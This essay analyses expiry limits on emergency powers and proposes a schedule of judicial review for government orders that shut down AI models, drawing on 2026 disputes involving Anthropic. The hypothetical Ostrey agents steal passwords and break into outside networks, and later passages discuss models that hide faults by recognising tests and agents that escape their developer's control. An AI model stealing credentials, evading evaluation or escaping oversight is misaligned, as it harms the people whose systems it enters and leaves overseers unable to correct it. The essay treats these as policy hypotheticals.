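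Canada's Emergencies Act has been used only once so far, starting on February 14, 2022, after protesters against Covid-19 rules had blocked border crossings and filled central Ottawa with trucks. The government banned certain gatherings and ordered banks to freeze protesters' accounts. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency a week later, and the government revoked it on February 23, while the Senate was still debating. The blockades had ended by then, so the pending Senate vote was probably not the only reason for stopping early, but ministers knew they would have to keep defending the emergency in public.

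The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, works under even shorter limits. It can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days without a hearing. In a market emergency, it can also suspend or change its own rules for up to ten business days. It can extend an emergency order if it finds the emergency continues, but only to 30 calendar days in total.

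In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC used this power to ban short selling in about 800 financial stocks. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The ban ended on October 8, less than three weeks after it began. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, later said that its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits. The commission had acted on poor information and regretted its decision, but the time limit kept the ban short.

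The SEC has also shown how an agency can get around a time limit. In the 1970s it kept shares in a mining company, Canadian Javelin, off the market for more than a year by issuing one ten-day suspension after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not keep renewing a suspension on the basis of the same circumstances. A short limit needs this rule, or officials will routinely renew the order each time it expires.

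CISA's emergency directives to federal agencies do not expire automatically. In January 2026, CISA closed ten of them at once, including the SolarWinds order of December 2020 and others dating from 2019. CISA explained that agencies had completed the required work or that a later standing directive now covered it. The delay did little harm, because an old instruction to patch software places almost no burden on agencies. Keeping an AI model shut down for five years because nobody had formally ended the order would do more harm.

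| Law | First limit | Who can continue it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Emergencies Act | One year | The president, by notice | 51 emergencies in force |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Seven days after reaching Parliament, then 30 days in all | Ministers, with new regulations that Parliament approves | Never used |
| Canada's Emergencies Act | A vote in Parliament, then 30 days | The cabinet, with another vote | Used once, for nine days |
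| SEC market emergency orders | Ten business days | The SEC, to 30 days in all | Short-selling ban ended within three weeks |
| CISA emergency directives | None | Continue automatically | Ten closed together in 2026 |

The sample is small, but Posner and Vermeule seem too pessimistic. The National Emergencies Act fails largely because the president renews his own powers and faces no consequences for doing so. The Canadian and American market rules did limit what officials could do. An order against an AI company is also easier to limit than most national emergencies. When the order expires, the company can turn its model back on, and if officials object, it has the money and lawyers to defend itself, which foreigners under sanctions rarely have.

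### Courts and inquiries

Courts are better at correcting the use of emergency powers than at ending an emergency, because their rulings can take years. In January 2024, a Canadian judge ruled that the government had acted unreasonably in declaring an emergency over blockades in 2022. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) upheld that ruling in January 2026. The court found that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe there was a national emergency, or that existing laws could not deal with the blockades. It also found that the measures had violated protesters' freedom of expression and their protection against unreasonable searches. The judgment may restrain future governments, but it came nearly four years after the emergency, too late to help people whose bank accounts had been frozen.

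It was also unusual: *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a commentary on the Canadian case, describes "reflexive deference" as the norm when courts review declarations of emergency. According to Diamond, American judges often refuse to decide whether an emergency exists because they see it as a political question. They are more willing to decide whether a statute allows a particular measure, as the Supreme Court did with Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, about a year after he imposed the first ones.

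Judges can work much faster if the law makes an emergency order lapse without their approval, because the government then has to get its evidence to the judge in time. If a company has to sue instead, it has to wait for the court. A judge will probably still defer to officials in the first week, when nobody knows much, but that is acceptable as long as the judge has to review the order again later.

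Knowing in advance that an inquiry will follow can improve officials' decisions during an emergency, although the inquiry itself does not end their powers. Canada's act requires the government to begin an inquiry within 60 days of the end of an emergency and to give Parliament the report within 360 days. A government therefore cannot avoid an inquiry by declaring the matter closed. Justice Paul Rouleau questioned ministers in public, including the prime minister, and reported in February 2023. He concluded, with some reluctance, that the cabinet had met the legal standard, but the courts later disagreed. The inquiry was still useful because it put the cabinet's reasoning on the record within a year, long before the first court ruling.

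### An illustrative schedule for an AI shutdown order

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry for an order or for the power to issue one. The following schedule illustrates how Congress could add an expiry for each. The exact numbers matter less than the sequence of steps.

| Stage | Who decides | What the government must show | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | One named official | An event listed in the statute has happened, and waiting could cause serious harm | After 72 hours |
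| Approval | A federal judge | Reasonable grounds to believe that the model has a specified fault, and that no narrower measure would work | 14 days later, on day 17 |
| First renewal | The same judge | The fault more likely than not remains | 30 days later, on day 47 |
| Each later renewal | Three judges | Clear and convincing evidence that the fault remains | After another 30 days |

The official can act alone for 72 hours because that is long enough to collect logs and swear a statement, but short enough to limit the damage from a false alarm. The 14 days match the limit on a temporary restraining order made without notice. After that, the standard of proof rises, which serves the same purpose as Ackerman's rising majorities. It would be impractical for Congress to vote every month on whether one company's model should stay off, and some members would vote based on whether they liked the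 company.

The government should have to meet the standard of proof for a fault that engineers can test, such as a skilled attacker still being able to get past the filters within a day. Once it has proved the fault, the seriousness of the possible harm can justify the stop even if the harm is unlikely. If the government had to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it would have to release a model with a 30% chance of helping someone start a pandemic.

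The official should publish a short notice within a week of the first order, naming the model, the kind of danger and the next deadline. A full report, due within 90 days of the order's end, should cover the evidence, the costs to customers and any disagreement among the experts, but leave out details that would help an attacker. Officials could not issue a new order on the same facts after one had lapsed, which is the rule from *SEC v. Sloan*. The same time limits should apply to any other federal order that in effect stops a model, because otherwise Commerce could avoid them with another export letter.

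The statute itself should expire after three years unless Congress passes it again, because AI changes so fast that the list of triggering events will be out of date by then. Orders in force when the statute expires should continue until their next deadline and then end. The National Emergencies Act is less clear about what continues after an emergency ends. It preserves any action or proceeding "not finally concluded or determined", and a lawyer could argue that this covers a continuing shutdown.

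Under this schedule, the government would have had to give a judge its evidence against Fable 5 by June 15, 2026, three days after its order. It would have needed a renewal on June 29, one day before it lifted the controls. The suspension might have lasted just as long, but Anthropic would have known by June 15 what the government alleged it had done wrong.

### One incident from start to finish

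Suppose a company called Ostrey sells AI agents that order supplies for other businesses. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, two customers report that the agents have used stolen passwords to enter other companies' systems. Ostrey blames a faulty setup at one customer and refuses to withdraw the agents. An official at the Department of Homeland Security checks the login records and finds unauthorised access to an outside network, which is one of the events listed in the statute. She orders Ostrey to take away the agents' tools at every customer. Her order will lapse at 9 a.m. on Thursday.

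On Wednesday she applies to a judge. Government engineers have reproduced the behaviour in two customers' setups, which have nothing in common, so Ostrey's explanation looks wrong. Several hospitals tell the judge that they will run short of supplies. He lets them keep using the agents if an employee approves each action, and he approves the rest of the order for 14 days. If the engineers had traced the logins to a human thief instead, the official would have had no evidence to show him, and the false alarm would have wasted three days.

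By day 17, Ostrey has retrained its model. The original failure no longer appears, but when outside testers give the agents an unfamiliar tool, they steal passwords in 6 of 2,000 trials. The judge finds that the fault more likely than not remains and renews the order for 30 days.

Its second repair passes 30,000 varied trials on day 33, which supports a failure rate below one in 10,000. The official gives 1% of customers their tools back and watches for a week, then widens access to 10%. On day 45 she asks to renew the order again for the remaining customers, because she suspects that the model has other faults. She has no failed test or suspicious log to support her suspicion. The three judges refuse, and the order ends on day 47. Her report is due by day 137.

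She may have been right. The schedule requires her to produce evidence for her suspicion within seven weeks, but it does not guarantee that Ostrey's model is safe. If the agents misbehave again, she can issue a new order the same morning.

### Could a deadline free a dangerous model?

The simplest objection to automatic expiry is that an order may lapse before a judge can rule on renewing it. If an official applies on Wednesday and the courthouse then loses power or the judge falls ill, the company may lawfully restart a rogue agent on Thursday morning. The remedy is to keep the order in force while an application is pending, provided the official applied before the deadline. That extension needs its own limit, perhaps 48 hours, after which the case passes to another judge who must be available at any hour. If the agent may have copied itself to other machines, the order should remain in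 force until a judge has ruled, however long that takes. Germany's constitution makes a comparable arrangement for its parliament, letting a smaller joint committee act if the full chambers cannot meet.

The government might also fail to prove a real fault, especially if the company controls the evidence. A judge should be able to infer that any test the company refuses to run, or any log it refuses to hand over, would have counted against it. This is fair because the company can easily avoid that inference by cooperating. The rule would not help if the logs were false and the company did not know, so an official who suspects this should be able to seek a renewal based on evidence of tampering alone.

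An adversary could wait out a stop whether or not it had a public deadline, because officials would lift it sooner or later. Hackers with an unreported jailbreak, for example, might keep quiet until Fable or a similar model was back in service. The jailbreak would be dangerous whenever the model returned. The protections against it are better filters, monitoring after the return and an official who can act again within minutes, which can all be used alongside a public deadline.

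A standard of proof that rises over time works poorly when a model behaves well in tests because it has recognised them. The better the model hides its fault, the less evidence the government has on day 47. Courts could treat signs of concealment, such as altered logs or internal activity that suggests the model has detected the test, as a fault in themselves. But these signs may be too weak to count as clear and convincing evidence, and current tools for reading a model's internal activity are not reliable enough to settle the question. For orders based on loss of control, Congress could therefore keep the lower standard of proof for longer, say six months, while still requiring a hearing every 30 days. More models would be stopped by mistake, but restarting a dangerous one could have irreversible effects.

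Setting an expiry date for the statute itself creates a different risk, that Congress will miss the deadline to renew it, as it may have done with the Defense Production Act in September 2026. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring an independent review six months before an AI shutdown law expires and guaranteeing a vote on renewal in both houses. If the law still lapses, officials can seek a restraining order against a company that is breaking another law.

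An order's expiry also doesn't force anyone to restart a model; it only ends the government's power to require that the model stay off. Ostrey's head of safety could keep the agents off after day 47, and would have good reason to if the company could be sued for the next break-in. It is reasonable to leave that decision to the company for most faults in a commercial product. But when an agent has already escaped its developer's control, there is no private decision-maker left to rely on, so those orders most need the pending-application rule and the longer period under a lower standard of proof.

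## When the order is lifted but control remains

A company may continue to do what officials want after they lift an emergency order against it. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30, 2026, it had obtained promises from Anthropic about future models and had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. An expiry date in the original order would not by itself have prevented the department from doing either.

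### How temporary control lasts

A company whose best product has been shut off will promise a lot to get it back. Its promise to repair the fault is fulfilled once the repair works, but promises about its future conduct may last indefinitely. In June, Anthropic promised both a repair and future cooperation with the government on release standards. The commitment to cooperate has no published end date.

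Officials can also control a company through requests if it expects that refusing would lead to an order. After the June order, every American developer had reason to expect this. The Constitution sets some limits on such pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop a gun-rights group, the Supreme Court ruled that officials may not threaten companies to punish views they dislike. But an AI company would have to prove the threat, and its case would be much weaker if officials were worried about hacking rather than the company's views.

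The June order also set a precedent, because Commerce treated using a model over the internet as an export. No court has approved this reading, and a later administration could abandon it. Until then, officials can apply it to any American model with foreign users, and nearly all American models have them.

Finally, a government can move emergency powers into permanent law. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. The emergency ended in November 2017, when a new law made milder versions of several of its powers available in ordinary times, including house searches and limits on suspects' movements. The new powers had an expiry date, but parliament made them permanent in 2021. Critics saw this as a permanent emergency, while the government could answer that police now needed a judge's approval for each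 search, unlike during the emergency. Both descriptions are accurate, and people disagree in much the same way about what happened in Washington in 2026.

### From the June order to an unpublished framework

The administration planned a standing arrangement before the emergency. On June 2, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the order asks developers to let officials see powerful new models before the public does. That summer the administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners first.

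*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 18 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. "Dictating" fits Commerce's June list of approved Mythos users, which had legal force, but it is too strong for a request to OpenAI unless OpenAI had reason to think it could not refuse.

The White House finished its framework for reviewing new models by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Some details emerged after officials met large technology companies on August 4. The framework would exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost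 ‘open’ models*.

In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read it were the big ones, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A startup cannot plan a release around rules it does not know. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and apparently in early December.

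Conner, writing in the legal publication Lawfare in October, calls the result a de facto licensing system. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Foreign testers had reason to worry about losing access to models. The June order had cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

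The case for Conner's label is that the government now has most of what a licensing authority needs. It sees models before release, and it can send an export letter to punish a developer that ignores its wishes. On this reading, the emergency gave officials a permanent power that Congress never voted for and Trump's own order had disclaimed.

The other reading is that the framework replaces improvised orders with a regular process. If officials test a model for a few weeks before release, they can raise objections before anyone depends on it. This is far less disruptive than giving a company 90 minutes to withdraw it. Companies also benefit from knowing what to expect. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, thought a final version could resolve weeks of uncertainty, although she said it was still an open question whether the framework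 was truly voluntary.

The administration had planned a review before the emergency, which weakens the simplest version of the critics' account. But the June order made a voluntary review much harder to refuse. The benefits of an orderly process are also mostly theoretical while its rules are secret. The government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch and still ordered its withdrawal three days after release, so giving the government early access does not protect a company from a sudden order.

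Officials have a good reason to keep some of the framework secret, because details of the tests could help attackers. But attackers gain nothing from knowing how long a review may last, or whether a developer can release its model if officials have not answered by then. Publishing those two rules would do much to show whether the government has a licensing system, in which a company must wait for an answer, or a chance to object, after which the company can release its model.

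### Why lifting an order can prevent a ruling

Only one lawsuit over the June order could have tested whether Commerce had the power to issue it. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23, it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order canceled, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Commerce lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case once access returned.

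Federal courts may decide only live disputes. If an order ends and a judge can no longer do anything useful for the person who sued, the case is moot and the judge has to dismiss it. A claim for money would survive, but people who challenge a federal order usually cannot win damages. An agency that expects to lose can therefore lift its order to avoid a ruling, without giving up its view of the law.

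Courts recognize two exceptions that keep a government from lifting an order just to end a lawsuit. One, called voluntary cessation, applies when a defendant chooses to stop the conduct being challenged. The case continues unless the defendant shows that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and promised not to put him back on the basis of what it then knew. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the promise did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again.

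The other exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". It applies only if the order is too short for a court to finish a case about it and there is a reasonable expectation that the same party will face the same treatment again. The Supreme Court relied on this exception in *SEC v. Sloan*, the case about rolling suspensions of trading in a mining company's shares, where each ten-day order expired long before a court could rule.

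Legion could have made a decent argument under either exception. Eighteen days is too short to complete a case, since the Supreme Court has treated even two years as too short. Commerce had also said in writing that it might reimpose the controls, a weaker assurance than the one the Court found insufficient in *Fikre*. The government could have replied that another order against the same supplier was speculative, and many judges presume that officials who end a policy do so in good faith. No judge had to weigh these arguments, because Legion had its product back and little reason to continue the case.

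Anthropic had more at stake than Legion and would have been the natural plaintiff, but it was negotiating with the officials it would have had to sue. When Legion filed its complaint, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration". A legal question this important should not depend on whether a small customer can afford to keep litigating.

An expiry date can also end an order before a court rules on it. In 2017 the US Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of a challenge to one of Trump's travel bans because the disputed part of the ban had expired. Short orders limit the damage of a bad decision but leave courts less time to rule on it. Automatic review by a judge within days would avoid this. In Canada, judges may instead decide a moot case if the question is important enough, which allowed them to rule on the 2022 emergency long after it had ended.

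### A measure the government did not lift

Anthropic's fight with the Defense Department did produce rulings, because the government kept its measures in force. It began with a contract dispute, not an AI incident. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

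On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

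Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked these measures in March. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued on August 27, cancelled the designation and the instruction to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had shown no urgency that would justify acting before the company could respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

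The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its officials hadn't acted as if they feared sabotage, either. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and afterwards his department kept negotiating a contract. Judges could compare officials' conduct with their claims in any emergency order, since officials who believe in a danger usually act on that belief.

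Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do, but it hardly explains why a company that makes boots for the army should stop using Claude in its accounts office.

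Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under that law. In April, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused to suspend the designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

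The judges disagreed about what the 2018 law means by a risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary, so a supplier that openly restricts what its product will do can count as such a risk. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at saboteurs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority has turned a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson raised a similar concern.

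The appeals court was also much more forgiving about urgency. It held that the need to move quickly allowed the department to exclude Anthropic first and hear from it later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court considered any mistake in skipping advance notice harmless, because Anthropic later saw the evidence, responded and lost. This rule is generous to officials. Hegseth had already made up his mind in public when he considered Anthropic's response, and he took until June 3 to reject it.

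Neither dispute is finished. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. On that date, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The prediction rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

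A court ended the widest restrictions after almost six months, but the Defense Department may still keep Claude out of its own systems. An official who issues the same measure under two laws can lose on one and keep much of what he wanted under the other. Congress may narrow the power. According to a forum post, *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026), a defence bill would forbid designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, but the post is weak evidence of what the bill contains.

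The ruling also creates a problem for emergency shutdown laws. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic told the court that it had no remote kill switch for Claude, but the AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to build one. If motive is irrelevant, a company could arguably become a supply-chain risk by obeying the Act, and Congress should rule this out in the text.

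### Restrictions and exceptions inside companies

Companies also forget to end temporary measures, or decide not to. In 2015, Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas. Google stopped the app from using the label and said it was working on longer-term fixes. Wired found the label still blocked in 2018, and so did the New York Times in 2023. By then Google defended the block as a deliberate choice, saying the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm. Google may well be right, but the block probably lasted partly because it caused Google almost no trouble. A filter that wrongly refuses a few harmless requests from each user can last for the same reason.

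OpenAI did better with GPT-2, an early text generator. It withheld the full version in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released progressively larger versions while it looked for signs of harm. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The restriction ended because OpenAI kept reviewing whether it was still needed. OpenAI's current ban on internet access for frontier models in training has no review date, and it could either be lifted or stay in place indefinitely.

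A temporary safeguard can also become standard for good reasons. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them, and called the step provisional. It released later models under the same level of protection. Those models were more capable, so the case for the safeguards was stronger.

Exceptions to safety rules are more dangerous when they last, and they are hard for outsiders to see because labs seldom publish them. The best-known example of a lasting exception comes from NASA, whose design rules did not allow foam to break off the space shuttle's fuel tank and hit the craft. This still happened on flight after flight without disaster, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance issue, until a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

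OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in May and June 2026, when they saw signs of forbidden activity by agents and let evaluations continue. Nothing indicates that anybody had granted the agents a formal exception. That would have been safer, because a formal exception would have had an owner and could have had an end date. A lab that lets a team break a safety rule in an emergency should record who allowed it and when the permission expires, and should count how often it grants the same exception. If it grants one every month, it has changed the rule and should review the exception as a rule change.

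### How an outsider can tell whether control has ended

Most of the useful signs are either public or noticeably missing. The table applies them to the June order and to the designation that Judge Lin struck down.

| Sign that control has ended | June export order | Designation struck down in California |
|---|---|---|
| A written decision ends the measure | Yes, Lutnick's letter of June 30 | Yes, the August judgment |
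| Promises made in return have an end date | None published | Anthropic made none |
| Officials need new facts to act again | No, Commerce may act if "circumstances" change, which it has not defined | Yes, while the court's order stands |
| A court or the agency has settled how far the power reaches | No | In part, with an appeal still open in October |
| No other measure does the same job | Unclear, because the review framework is secret | No, the second designation still keeps Claude out of the department's systems |
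| Users have their access back | Yes, with a stricter filter on Fable | Yes, outside the Defense Department |

If developers keep showing officials their models early and limiting the first users when no order requires it, they may find the arrangement useful, or they may fear the consequences of refusing. Outsiders cannot tell which as long as every developer agrees. The clearest evidence that developers are free to refuse would be a company that declined a request, released its model anyway and received no letter in response.
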